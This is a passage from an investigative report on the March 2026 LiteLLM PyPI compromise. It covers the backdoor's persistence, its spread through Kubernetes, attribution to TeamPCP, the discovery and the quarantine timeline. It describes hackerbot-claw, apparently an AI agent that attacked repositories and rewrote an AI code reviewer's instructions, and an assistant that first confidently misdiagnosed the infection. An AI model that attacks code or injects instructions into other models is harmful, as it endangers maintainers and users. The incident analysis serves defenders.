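After gathering secrets, the collector installed the backdoor as a file called `sysmon.py` in a settings folder in the user's home directory. It registered the file with systemd, the part of most Linux systems that starts background services and restarts them if they fail. Systemd listed the service as "System Telemetry Service". Installing it did not require administrator rights.

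The backdoor waited five minutes and then contacted `checkmarx.zone` every 50 minutes. If the server replied with the address of a new program, the backdoor downloaded and ran that program, so the attackers could decide weeks later what to do with an infected machine. Snyk gives the interval as five minutes, but Trend Micro, like Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, found an initial wait of 300 seconds and then 3,000 seconds between checks, so Snyk seems to have confused the two.

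Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove the backdoor, because it was a separate file outside the package. The backdoor could remain even after a user upgraded LiteLLM and restarted the machine.

The backdoor ignored any reply that contained a YouTube address, and the server was returning one when Trend Micro checked. The backdoors were still installed and checking in, and the attackers could have replaced the YouTube link at any time, so Trend Micro overstated the effect when it concluded that the attackers had switched off every infected machine at once. None of these teams published a copy of a further program delivered to LiteLLM's victims, so the purpose of any such program is unknown.

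On the FutureSearch engineer's Mac, the code created `sysmon.py` at 11:07 UTC, but the file was empty. FutureSearch credits the forced restart two minutes later with interrupting the installation. Even a complete file would not have started automatically on that computer, because Macs do not have systemd.

### Spread through Kubernetes

Many companies run their software with Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and programs run inside containers grouped into units called pods. A container normally isolates a program from the rest of the node. Kubernetes often gives a pod a service account token, a secret that lets the pod's programs send requests to the system that controls the cluster.

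If the collector found such a token, it used the token to request every secret stored in the cluster. It then requested a list of nodes and tried to create a pod on each one, with a name beginning `node-setup-`. These pods requested unusually broad privileges, including access to the node's entire disk. Each pod wrote the backdoor onto the node itself and started it there. If this worked, deleting the infected container would not have removed the backdoor, which was running outside it.

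StepSecurity warns that one infected program could silently put a backdoor on every node in a cluster. This would work only if the program's Kubernetes token allowed it to create the necessary pods. Reading every secret in the cluster also requires special permission, and a standard Kubernetes setup normally gives ordinary applications neither permission. Trend Micro lists spreading between nodes as a capability of the code but found no confirmed case of it.

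According to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, the collector also ran kubectl, the standard tool for managing Kubernetes, and recorded the secrets it returned. On an engineer's laptop with working kubectl access, the code could therefore have read any cluster secrets the engineer was allowed to see, without a service account token.

### The same attack on a laptop and a server

Suppose a developer has a Linux laptop and writes programs that use LiteLLM as an SDK. The laptop holds an SSH key and a `.env` file with keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. Her company also runs the LiteLLM proxy on a server inside a Kubernetes cluster. Both machines installed LiteLLM from PyPI on the morning of 24 March. (The official proxy image for Docker did not contain either malicious version, according to LiteLLM, so a server running that image would have been unaffected.)

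| Machine | Version 1.82.7 | Version 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop using only the SDK | Code stays on disk and does not run unless something imports the proxy module | Code runs when Python next starts in that environment |
| Server running the proxy | Code runs when the proxy next starts | Code runs when Python next starts, and again when the proxy module loads |

A developer with LiteLLM 1.82.7 on her laptop can call a model without triggering the malicious code, which runs only when something imports the proxy module. FutureSearch's tool classifies developers in this position as safe. Datadog more cautiously advises treating the machine as compromised unless the developer can show that the code never ran. This is better advice, because a test or plug-in might have imported the proxy module without her knowledge.

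With 1.82.8, the malicious code can run even if she never starts her own program. If her editor starts Python in that environment to check a file, the collector reads her SSH key and both AI keys, tries to upload them and installs the backdoor. The laptop may freeze within minutes, but the upload may have finished by then.

When a server starts the LiteLLM proxy with version 1.82.7, the collector copies the server's environment variables. In a typical setup these include the proxy's master key, the address and password of its database, and the key that decrypts the AI provider keys stored there. None of the published analyses describes the malware opening LiteLLM's database. But with those credentials, attackers who could reach the database over the network could have read every provider key in it without interrupting the proxy's service.

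Version 1.82.8 would have taken the same secrets from the server, but much more noticeably. Trend Micro describes production systems with their processors at full load and containers shut down for using too much memory. Kubernetes usually restarts a container that fails this way. Each restart would have started Python again and given the collector another chance to finish.

### From the code to a particular machine

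How far the malicious code got on a given machine depended on the user's permissions, the installed tools, the firewall and whether the machine ran out of memory first, so it can't be determined from the code alone.

During a test run, StepSecurity's monitoring recorded a request to the AWS metadata address, a connection to `models.litellm.cloud` and the growing number of Python processes. These observations confirm that the code looked for cloud credentials and tried to upload data. StepSecurity says that the run "confirmed every stage of the attack chain", but its published observations do not show the backdoor receiving a program or the malware spreading through a cluster.

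The FutureSearch laptop is the best-documented real infection, but even there it is uncertain whether the malware uploaded the stolen data. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, which inferred from the code and the traces on the disk that the malware had collected and encrypted his credentials. Later in the same session, it said only that the upload "may have succeeded" before the machine crashed. The engineer had no record of the network traffic that could confirm this. He checked his company's Kubernetes cluster and found none of the malicious pods.

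Traces on a machine can help show how far the attack got. A file called `sysmon.py` in the expected folder shows that the collector ran at least as far as installing the backdoor. `litellm_init.pth` shows only that somebody installed 1.82.8, and its absence does not rule out 1.82.7. A logged connection to `models.litellm.cloud` suggests an attempted upload, and if the log also records a large amount of outgoing data, the upload probably succeeded. Without such a log, the owner has to assume that the attackers have every secret the affected account could reach.

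## Who carried it out, and how investigators linked it to other attacks

Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacked several other software projects in the same month. Researchers at Wiz found the same RSA public key in the malware used against LiteLLM, Trivy, and KICS, a cloud configuration scanner made by the security company Checkmarx. Snyk calls this match the strongest technical link between the three attacks.

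### What the shared key shows

Anyone who decoded the Trivy malware after 19 March could have copied its public key into their own malware, perhaps to throw suspicion on TeamPCP, but without the matching private key they could not have read the passwords they stole. A thief who wanted the passwords would have used a new key. So the same people, or partners who shared one private key, almost certainly had access to the data from all three attacks. Datadog Security Labs also found the key in the malicious versions of Telnyx, the telephone-services package.

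The key does not identify who uploaded the packages to PyPI. One group could have broken in and passed the encrypted files to another. Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy's running record of the attacks, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), describes TeamPCP as a loose group of people who sell access, run networks of hacked machines and extort victims.

The domain `checkmarx.zone` is nearly as good a link. The attackers used it against Checkmarx on 23 March, and the backdoor in the LiteLLM packages checked it for new programs to run. An imitator who left that address in the code would have given the Checkmarx attackers control of every infected machine.

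Other similarities are weaker evidence. All three attacks packed stolen data into an archive called `tpcp.tar.gz`, but anyone can copy a file name. The attackers registered their domains through one registrar and rented servers from one hosting company, but both companies have other customers. Trend Micro also compared two of the servers with JARM, which fingerprints a server by how it sets up encrypted connections. The fingerprints were identical, but that doesn't justify Trend Micro's conclusion that one operator controlled both machines. The fingerprint was consistent with AdaptixC2, a free program for controlling hacked computers, so two strangers running it with the same settings might have produced the same result.

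### The group's own claims

TeamPCP operated openly. According to Snyk, its malware contained the words "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", and the group ran public channels on the messaging service Telegram. Boost Security recorded that two accounts posted taunts in Trivy's discussion forum at 00:01 UTC on 20 March, a few hours after the Trivy attack. One read "teampcp owns you", though anyone with a GitHub account could have posted these messages.

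The vandalism is better evidence because it required stolen access. On 22 March somebody renamed 44 of Aqua Security's internal repositories and gave them the description "TeamPCP Owns Aqua Security". A nearly identical message appeared on BerriAI's repositories two days later, a little over two hours after the first malicious upload. Nothing suggests a second intruder, although a rival who had broken in separately could have signed TeamPCP's name.

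### How one theft led to the next

Trend Micro concludes that the secrets the attackers stole through Trivy opened the way to the later attacks, though the evidence is better for some than for others:

| Date in March | Target | What the attackers published | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 22 | npm, the JavaScript package index | A worm inside dozens of packages | npm tokens stolen from build machines |
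| 23 | Checkmarx | Malicious versions of two GitHub Actions steps and two code editor extensions | Stolen Checkmarx credentials, which Trend Micro traces to Trivy |
| 24 | LiteLLM | Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | A PyPI token, which LiteLLM traces to Trivy |
| 27 | Telnyx | Versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | Not publicly established |

The npm worm automated what the attackers otherwise did by hand. On each infected machine, it looked for npm tokens and worked out which packages each token could publish. It then raised those packages' version numbers, copied in their original descriptions so that nothing looked odd, and republished them with itself inside. Trend Micro reports that it infected 28 packages from one publisher, EmilGroup, in under a minute. The security company Aikido named it CanisterWorm because it took its instructions from a canister, a program on the Internet Computer blockchain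 network. No domain registrar or hosting company can take a canister offline.

According to ramimac's summary of later Wiz research, the attackers checked which stolen secrets still worked using TruffleHog, an open-source tool that finds and validates secrets. Within 24 hours they were listing the users, servers and stored files in victims' cloud accounts.

The attackers might have obtained the Telnyx token through the LiteLLM malware, but Datadog Security Labs does not say where the token came from. Datadog shows that the attackers changed their method within three days. The Telnyx packages downloaded what looked like a sound file, `ringtone.wav`, and decrypted its audio data to produce a program that steals secrets.

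Microsoft (2026) reported in late April that the campaign had also reached the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden and the Docker images for KICS. Later entries in ramimac's list include packages from TanStack, Mistral AI and Red Hat, as well as about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. The list has a separate category for attacks that only resemble TeamPCP's. The distinction is needed because the group named its own later campaigns "Mini Shai-Hulud", after an earlier worm it did not create.

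### What is known about TeamPCP

*TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) profiled the group seven weeks before it attacked LiteLLM. In December 2025, the group had released a worm that spread through cloud servers whose control systems were open to the internet. Morag thought the group wanted a large network of hacked machines from which it could steal data, deploy ransomware, extort victims and mine cryptocurrency.

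The group has also used the names PCPcat, Persy_PCP, ShellForce and DeadCatx3. The security company CrowdStrike calls it Altered Spider, and Google calls it UNC6780, according to an 8 April report by SANS Internet Storm Center. "UNC" stands for "uncategorised", a label Google uses for clusters of activity that it has not yet assigned to an established group.

Researchers disagree about when the group began. Pluto Security thinks the group built its credential-stealing code during earlier cryptocurrency-mining attacks. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026), in *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, trace the group to 2020 and blame it for ShadowRay 2.0, a 2025 campaign against servers running Ray, a system for spreading AI work across many machines. Their best evidence is the domain `masscan.cloud`. A hacked Ray server downloaded malware from it in July 2025, five months before the name TeamPCP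 appeared in public. TeamPCP's GitHub account later listed the domain as its website, and by April 2026 one of the domain's subdomains sent visitors to the group's Telegram channel. Only someone who controls a domain can add a subdomain, so TeamPCP probably controlled `masscan.cloud` by then.

The link to 2020 is weaker because it depends heavily on reused script and folder names, which one group can copy from another. Lumelsky and Elbaz say they cannot tell whether the older group changed its name, shared members with TeamPCP or worked closely with it. ramimac therefore marks the claim that TeamPCP was behind ShadowRay 2.0 as misleading.

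Money seems to have been the main motive. Trend Micro found a dark web site where TeamPCP listed its victims and invited offers. According to ramimac, TeamPCP sold access to Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, two groups known for stealing data and demanding payment, and to the ransomware operation Vect, with which it announced a partnership in March. These ties concern what happened to access after it was stolen, so they are not evidence that Lapsus$ took part in the break-in at LiteLLM.

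One script, written for Kubernetes clusters, does not fit a simple profit motive. By 22 March, a server address that the npm worm used was also distributing this script. It checked each machine's time zone and language settings. If they were Iranian, it started a container called `kamikaze` on every node, which deleted the node's files and forced a restart. Elsewhere it installed a backdoor. Lumelsky and Elbaz could not establish whether the script had destroyed anything, partly because Iran's internet connections were badly disrupted at the time.

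Trend Micro considered three explanations for the wiper: a Russian criminal hostile to Iran, a deliberate false trail, or several parties working together. Some analysts also thought the group was Russian because its malware checked for Russian language settings, but ramimac dismisses this because malware of every origin commonly does the same. Trend Micro concluded with moderate confidence that the group was a small criminal team familiar with Western culture. Its evidence included a joke in English internet slang and file dates set to 26 October 1985, a date from the film *Back to the Future*. The evidence is thin, although the conclusion has held up rather well.

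### The arrests in Perth

On 26 August 2026, police searched homes in and around Perth, Western Australia, and charged two men. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation named them as Ruben Ian Thomson, 21, and Louis Michael Gaebler, 23, according to The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. Thomson faces eight charges, including unauthorised modification of data and dealing with at least $100,000 in proceeds of crime. Gaebler faces six related charges. The maximum sentences add up to 56 years for Thomson and 26 for Gaebler, though courts often let sentences for several offences run at the same time.

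ramimac (2026), in *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, transcribes the press conference of 27 August. An FBI official there called Thomson the alleged leader of TeamPCP, and the Australian police alleged that the syndicate had written the malware itself. They estimated that it had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stolen over half a million credentials. Vicens, in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*, adds that according to an FBI advisory from July, some victims later faced extortion.

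These are allegations, and the inclusion of both men in a list of "Known Members" on ramimac's site does not establish their guilt. The public statements also don't link either man to LiteLLM in particular. The FBI official described an attack in March that hid malicious code in updates to development tools, but declined to name the tools. Police said they had taken about 100 terabytes of data from a single address and had not finished examining it. If the private RSA key is among those files, it would link its owner to the secrets stolen from LiteLLM's users far more directly than any evidence made public so far.

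The FBI was still investigating other people in several countries. LiteLLM's second compromise came eight weeks after the arrests, but the timing doesn't establish whether TeamPCP was involved.

### Whether the attackers used AI

Snyk describes hackerbot-claw, the bot that attacked Trivy's repository in February, as a part of TeamPCP's operation that used an AI agent to find targets. The evidence that the bot ran on AI is much stronger than the evidence that it belonged to TeamPCP.

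*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) is a detailed account published on 1 March, while the bot was still active. The bot's GitHub profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", an Anthropic model, and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. The bot attacked at least seven repositories in ten days. It used the same malicious command each time but found different ways to get it to run. It hid the command in a branch name in a Microsoft project and in file names in a Datadog project. In another project it rewrote the instructions for an AI code reviewer, which detected the trick and refused to follow them.

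This adaptability fits an AI agent, and BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* identifies the agent as OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson's (2026) advisory for open-source maintainers, also calls the campaign autonomous. But anyone can write anything in a GitHub profile, and Datadog, whose code the bot attacked, says more cautiously that the attacker "claimed" to be an AI agent. The bot probably used AI, though outsiders can't tell how much a person guided it.

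The connection to TeamPCP depends on who stole Aqua's access token. Sharma blamed the bot, but GitHub's logs point to the earlier intruder, MegaGame10418. Trivy's maintainers initially thought that one attacker ran both accounts. According to Robert, they based this on matching country codes, matching software identifiers and use of the same stolen token. Aqua later took a different view, reporting in a post-mortem quoted by ramimac that the bot's software identifier and behaviour differed from those in the other events it had examined.

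Two unrelated attackers could have stolen the shared token a day apart through the same vulnerability. The bot evidently had the token, because Boost Security found that Aqua's automated account had created branches named with a robot and a lobster emoji, which the bot used as a signature. The bot could have stolen it without an accomplice. Sharma's logs show its command running inside Trivy's vulnerable build job on 28 February, and 19 minutes later somebody used the token to deface the project's front page in the bot's name.

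Snyk's inference is weak. It holds only if the bot's operator was also working with the people who returned to Trivy in March. Snyk gives no evidence of that, and Aqua's comparison counts against it.

Xygeni infers that the attackers had help from AI because the malware is so thorough. This may well be true, since so many programmers used AI assistants by 2026, but a long list of files to steal is poor evidence for it. Trend Micro dates the first version of the group's tools to December 2025 and a hardened second version to February, so the attackers had months to extend the list. They could also borrow published techniques. The script that MegaGame10418 used against Trivy credited a public collection of hacking techniques for its method of reading secrets from memory.

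Lumelsky and Elbaz say ShadowRay 2.0 involved AI-assisted malware development. If TeamPCP ran that campaign, it had already written malware with AI before it attacked LiteLLM. That would make Xygeni's guess more plausible, but it would not show that anyone used AI to write the code in the LiteLLM packages.

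## How it was discovered

Callum McMahon is a machine learning engineer at FutureSearch with no training in security research. When his laptop ran out of memory on 24 March, he investigated the crash by asking Claude Code questions, and FutureSearch published the conversation within two days. The transcript shows what he and the assistant believed at each point, including the mistakes that people tend to leave out when they write from memory.

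The published record is incomplete. McMahon, posting as Fibonar on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, said he had left out the detailed logs because the assistant had searched his whole machine. He also sent two emails outside the session, and clarified the timeline only after a reader asked whether he had sent them. There is little reason to doubt that he did, since he mentions an email to LiteLLM's maintainers in one of his later instructions in the session.

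### From a frozen laptop to a file

At 10:58 UTC, six minutes after the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8, the code editor Cursor started one of FutureSearch's plug-ins, and the installer fetched LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. Python processes multiplied, and McMahon saw about 11,000 in a list of running programs. He forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09.

Four minutes later he described the crash to Claude Code. The processes had all been running the same kind of Python command, which decoded a block of base64 and executed the result. Claude Code first answered that this pattern "is not malware", because Python tools often pass code around this way, and that the most likely cause was one of its own sessions stuck in a loop.

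Much of that answer was about the wrong shutdown, one at 01:36 when McMahon was not using the laptop. It also told him that nothing had installed itself to survive a restart, although the malware's empty `sysmon.py` had been on the disk since 11:07.

McMahon had photographed the screen during the crash. He typed in the first characters of the base64 text from the photo, and the assistant decoded them into two ordinary lines of Python. It treated these as further support for its theory. McMahon objected that the 01:36 shutdown was a separate event and told it to keep investigating. The assistant then blamed Cursor, which had been installing an update at 10:59. The assistant's timeline listed the LiteLLM download a minute earlier, but the assistant did not treat it as suspicious and advised him to turn off Cursor's automatic updates.

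A background search of the installed packages for the text McMahon had copied from his photo led to `litellm_init.pth`. At 11:40 the assistant identified the package as malware.

It was far more useful from then on. It worked out why the processes had multiplied and listed the secrets on the laptop that the malware could have read, including SSH keys, Google Cloud credentials and database passwords in several project files. It used Cursor's log to trace the package to the plug-in. It found that GitHub had no release matching 1.82.8, which suggested somebody had uploaded the package straight to PyPI.

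The assistant had spent most of the 27 minutes between the first question and the correct answer defending innocent explanations. McMahon wrote that it took "some healthy skepticism" to make it look for malice. One Hacker News commenter argued that anyone should treat base64 passed to Python on the command line as highly suspicious from the start. A security specialist might therefore have reached the correct answer sooner, though McMahon would have needed time to find one.

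### Confirmation and disclosure

McMahon assumed that others had already reported the problem and asked the assistant to look for their reports. It found none. Although he hadn't asked whom to contact, it gave him PyPI's security address and LiteLLM's page for private reports. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, highlights that the assistant supplied the PyPI address.

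To avoid blaming the wrong package, McMahon then had the assistant download a fresh copy of LiteLLM 1.82.8 in an isolated Docker container and inspect it without running it. At 11:58 the assistant confirmed that PyPI was still serving the malicious file. McMahon emailed PyPI in the same minute and LiteLLM's maintainers at 12:00.

FutureSearch published a warning at 12:02. The assistant had drafted it in under three minutes, and McMahon soon asked for a "much less sloppy" version. By 12:04 he had shared it on three Reddit forums. FutureSearch's timeline places the Reddit posts 72 minutes after the first symptom, but they were actually 72 minutes after the upload at 10:52.

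Later in the session, McMahon infected the laptop again when he double-clicked the advisory to read it, which opened Cursor and started the plug-in. The assistant had deleted the malicious files from the installer's cache, but the plug-in requested LiteLLM again. He was on a call with his manager at the time and watched the laptop begin to freeze.

A GitHub user called isfinne also discovered the attack and warned the public before McMahon did. Boost Security records that isfinne opened an issue, a public problem report, in LiteLLM's repository at 11:48, with the malicious file and version in the title. Snyk credits McMahon with this report, probably by mistake. FutureSearch lists its own emails to PyPI and the maintainers separately from the GitHub issue, where it says the community was tracking the attack.

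A third person, dot_treo, was setting up a new project when their laptop ran out of memory. In a Hacker News post, *Litellm 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI are compromised*, dot_treo warned about a block of base64 in `proxy_server.py`. The crash suggests that the laptop had 1.82.8, which also contained the altered file. Snyk dates the post to 12:36, but it could be somewhat older, because dot_treo wrote that the versions had been uploaded only about an hour earlier.

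FutureSearch says it was the first to report the package to PyPI, and PyPI's figures are consistent with that. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. That would be 11:58, the minute of McMahon's email, if PyPI counted from the appearance of 1.82.7 at 10:39, or 12:11 if it counted from 1.82.8. PyPI does not name the sender of the first report. It mentions 13 reports submitted through a form on its website, but McMahon did not say he had used that form.

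### Reports from people outside security

McMahon asked Hacker News whether security workers would find more reports from non-specialists helpful or "a headache". Most who replied were pleased with his report. The commenters were mostly anonymous, so the jobs they described are hard to check, but several seemed to draw on direct experience.

One commenter had run programmes that receive vulnerability reports for large companies. In their experience, most of the trouble came from people who asked for money after submitting anything that looked like a flaw, sometimes with fragments of output from a free scanning tool. Good reports went straight to the engineers, and McMahon's was good. Another commenter suggested using language models to sort reports. A third replied that people with language models could produce enough spam to overwhelm any such system, and cited curl, the widely used download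 tool, whose maintainers refuse low-quality AI-generated reports.

McMahon's case doesn't settle that argument, because his report was easy to verify. He named a specific file in a specific version, which anyone could download and examine. A report of a subtle programming flaw can take an expert hours to check, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The sharpest criticism was about how McMahon handled the infected laptop. A commenter who works in security admired the discovery but thought he should have isolated the laptop and called his company's security staff as soon as he suspected malware. McMahon had instead reopened Cursor, which showed the risk of continuing to use the machine. Another commenter objected to letting an AI assistant handle live malware, since it could have run the code by accident and a person can download a package into a container with a command or two. McMahon had told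 the assistant twice not to run the code, and nothing in the transcript suggests that it did.

Other people had trouble working out whom to tell. dot_treo did not know how to reach PyPI, and instead emailed the maintainers and posted on Hacker News. PyPI's website has a button for reporting malware, but only logged-in users can see it. One commenter called this an unfortunate barrier. Another defended it, arguing that attackers with dozens of accounts could otherwise flood PyPI with false reports, as they had just done to LiteLLM's users on GitHub.

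### The attempt to bury the warning

About an hour after isfinne's issue appeared, the attackers flooded it with comments. According to Snyk, 73 accounts posted 88 comments in 102 seconds, between 12:44 and 12:46. At 12:49 the attackers used Krrish Dholakia's stolen GitHub account to close the issue as "not planned", the label for work that maintainers don't intend to do.

The spam continued. Boost Security later downloaded all 334 comments and classed 293 as noise. Those 293 came from 123 accounts and repeated eight stock phrases, such as "Thanks, that helped!" and "Great explanation, thanks for sharing." A user looking for advice on the page would have found mostly thank-you messages, although nobody had posted a solution.

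About three-quarters of the accounts were more than two years old, the oldest dated from 2009, and most had public code and what looked like real names. Boost believes they belonged to real developers whose logins the attackers had stolen. That would explain the profiles, but Boost does not report hearing from any of the owners.

Rami McCarthy found that 76 per cent of the accounts had also spammed the public discussion of the Trivy attack a few days earlier. Boost checked this against its own data, though it had saved only the first 100 of the 772 comments in the Trivy discussion. It found 95 spam accounts in those comments, and 89 of them also appeared under the LiteLLM issue, where they made up 72 per cent of the 123 accounts. The remaining Trivy comments could only add matches, so McCarthy's figure is credible.

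Boost concludes that one operator ran both floods. A seller could have rented the same accounts to two customers, but an unrelated customer is unlikely because the LiteLLM spam was ordered minutes before the attackers closed the same issue from inside the company.

The attempt to hide the attack came too late. McMahon had emailed PyPI 46 minutes before the flood began, and his warning was already on Reddit. By Snyk's timing, the Hacker News thread had been up for eight minutes when the flood started. The attackers also could not block private reports to PyPI, which quarantined the project soon afterwards. Discussion moved to the Hacker News thread and to a second GitHub issue, which Snyk says was opened at 13:48.

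At 13:03 FutureSearch updated its post to say that LiteLLM's author was "very likely fully compromised", citing the issue's closure and the spam comments. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one user called the comments "bonkers" and hoped they were not normal for the project. Users who reached the closed issue from a search or a link had to pick the real warnings out of several hundred comments.

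### Whether only a bug gave the attack away

Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) attributes the discovery to the attackers' accidental fork bomb. The two discoverers who described their experience broadly agree. dot_treo thought the malware might otherwise have gone unnoticed for "quite a bit longer", and McMahon found it strange that such an elaborate program had failed because it lacked the `-S` option, which makes Python skip .pth files. Another Hacker News user reported that installing a package that depended on LiteLLM had locked up their laptop. Nobody has published how isfinne found the file.

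These people noticed the malware so quickly because of the bug. It might have been caught anyway, since at least one automated scanner had flagged it before any of them raised the alarm.

Package Analysis, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), runs newly published packages and monitors what they do. Its finding that version 1.82.8 executed commands associated with malicious behaviour appears in OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages. The finding is timestamped 11:15:14 UTC on 24 March, 23 minutes after the upload and 33 minutes before isfinne's issue. GCVE's copy of the entry, *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), labels this as the time of the report.

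Hardly anyone could have acted on that finding at 11:15, apparently because the result was not passed on quickly. The database did not import it until the morning of 26 March. The database's first record of the attack came from Google's open-source security team at 22:11 on 24 March, long after the news was public. PyPI probably did not receive the scanner's result directly either, since it should then have counted a report earlier than it did.

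The security company Sonatype claims in *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) that its tools detected and blocked both versions even faster, "within seconds of publication". Sonatype sells that blocking service and published no log to support the claim, though automatic checks can work at that speed. Even if the claim is accurate, it describes protection for Sonatype's customers. The article credits a GitHub user with the first public report and does not mention an earlier warning to PyPI.

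Hacker News readers argued about whether PyPI itself should have caught the file. PyPI publishes new uploads without waiting for a scan, which one commenter called negligent, given how crudely the attackers had hidden their code. Willison replied that holding packages back would imply a promise of safety that PyPI could not keep. Another reader thought a simple rule against .pth files that start other programs would have caught 1.82.8 in under a second, though it would also have flagged a few legitimate packages.

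Boost Security reports that the researcher Adnan Khan saw messages on a TeamPCP Telegram channel that morning announcing another large supply chain attack and hinting at a project with more than 35,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Boost began investigating, and McCarthy identified LiteLLM as the target. Boost gives the times of the messages as 7:50 and 8:13 AM but doesn't specify a time zone. The messages came more than two hours before the uploads if those times are in UTC, but after them if they are in US Eastern time.

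The attack on Telnyx three days later is a rough comparison. Published accounts of that malware describe no fork bomb, but PyPI still received its first report 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload, only 26 minutes slower than for LiteLLM. Researchers were already on alert by then, so the comparison probably understates how much the fork bomb bug sped up the discovery of the LiteLLM attack.

There is less evidence that scanners alone would have been enough to catch version 1.82.7, which had no fork bomb. OpenSSF's finding covers only 1.82.8. FutureSearch added 1.82.7 to its warning at 12:30, after people had begun examining the newer release. If the attackers had stopped at 1.82.7, Sonatype's customers might have been safe, but no published evidence shows that anyone else would have been warned that morning.

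## How long the packages were available and how often they were downloaded

The packages were available until PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, but published accounts differ by more than two hours about when that happened. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a follow-up posted the day after the attack, says the packages were available for 46 minutes and downloaded 46,996 times. PyPI's incident report gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

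| Source | How long | End of the period (UTC) | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | About 11:20 | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 11:25 | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 13:11 or 13:24 | Over 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 | Not given |
| Xygeni | About 5.5 hours | About 16:00 | Not given |

Xygeni's figure runs until PyPI had deleted the two versions, but the quarantine had stopped installers from fetching them long before that. LiteLLM's incident page uses the same end time, listing anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 as possibly affected. That is a sensible period to search, but the packages were available for only part of it.

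### When PyPI blocked the project

PyPI cannot have blocked LiteLLM at 11:25, because Callum McMahon's assistant downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58. The assistant used a new Docker container, so the file was not left over from his earlier installation. FutureSearch published the record of that download within a day or so of the 11:25 figure, apparently without noticing the conflict.

PyPI's timings also rule out a quarantine at 11:25. The first report reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, no earlier than 11:58, and PyPI quarantined the packages 1 hour 12 minutes after that. Neither FutureSearch nor LiteLLM says where its shorter figure came from.

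The text of PyPI's report gives intervals instead of clock times and doesn't specify which upload they start from. The quarantine began at 13:11 if they start from the upload of 1.82.7 at 10:39, or at 13:24 if they start from the upload of 1.82.8 at 10:52.

The earlier time is more likely because the first report would then coincide with McMahon's email to PyPI, and the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), credits him as the reporter. PyPI also calls the whole interval the "total exposure time", which should start with the first malicious file. But if PyPI counted only reports sent through its website form, the later time, 13:24, could still be right.

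Snyk gives no source for its time of 13:38, which is later than both, though "approximately three hours" is a fair rounding for either of the earlier times. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* also says about three hours. According to Snyk, PyPI lifted the quarantine at 15:27, after the malicious versions had been removed. The quarantine prevented anyone from installing any version of LiteLLM for roughly two hours.

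Anyone with a Google account can check the time. PyPI sends a record of every download to a public database on Google's BigQuery service. This query, adapted from the examples in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, counts downloads of 1.82.8 minute by minute:

```sql
SELECT TIMESTAMP_TRUNC(timestamp, MINUTE) AS at_minute,
       COUNT(*) AS downloads
FROM `bigquery-public-data.pypi.file_downloads`
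WHERE file.project = 'litellm'
  AND file.version = '1.82.8'
  AND DATE(timestamp) = '2026-03-24'
GROUP BY at_minute
ORDER BY at_minute
```

Downloads should drop sharply in the minute the quarantine took effect. They might not fall to zero, because Xygeni found that the files were still accessible on PyPI's delivery network after they were deleted from the index. An installer looking for LiteLLM would not have found them, but someone with the exact URL could still have downloaded them.

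An error of two hours matters to a company searching its records. LiteLLM's incident page offers two user-contributed scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the malicious versions. Both cover only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. The page tells users to adjust the period to cover 24 March, but someone who changed only the date would miss every job that started in the last 27 to 40 minutes before the quarantine.

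### Why the short figure survived

The shorter estimate spread early. On the day of the attack, Willison (2026) correctly put the window at "just a few hours" in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. But the next day, his post *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) passed on FutureSearch's figure of 46 minutes and its exact-looking download count to the many programmers who read his blog. Dholakia and Jaff repeated "about 40 minutes" in their write-up of the town hall on 27 March.

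PyPI did not publish its timings until April, and its report doesn't mention the shorter figures, so readers could easily miss the contradiction. On 4 April the security site pipebreach (2026) still gave 11:25 and 46 minutes. FutureSearch's checking tool also gives 46 minutes.

The short window looks like an ordinary mistake that other people copied. LiteLLM had an obvious reason to report one, but FutureSearch did not, because its staff had found the malware and were trying to show how far it had spread.

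### The slower response to Telnyx

Three days later PyPI had to block the compromised Telnyx package. PyPI gives timings for both:

| Interval | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| First report to quarantine | 1 hour 12 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Upload to quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |

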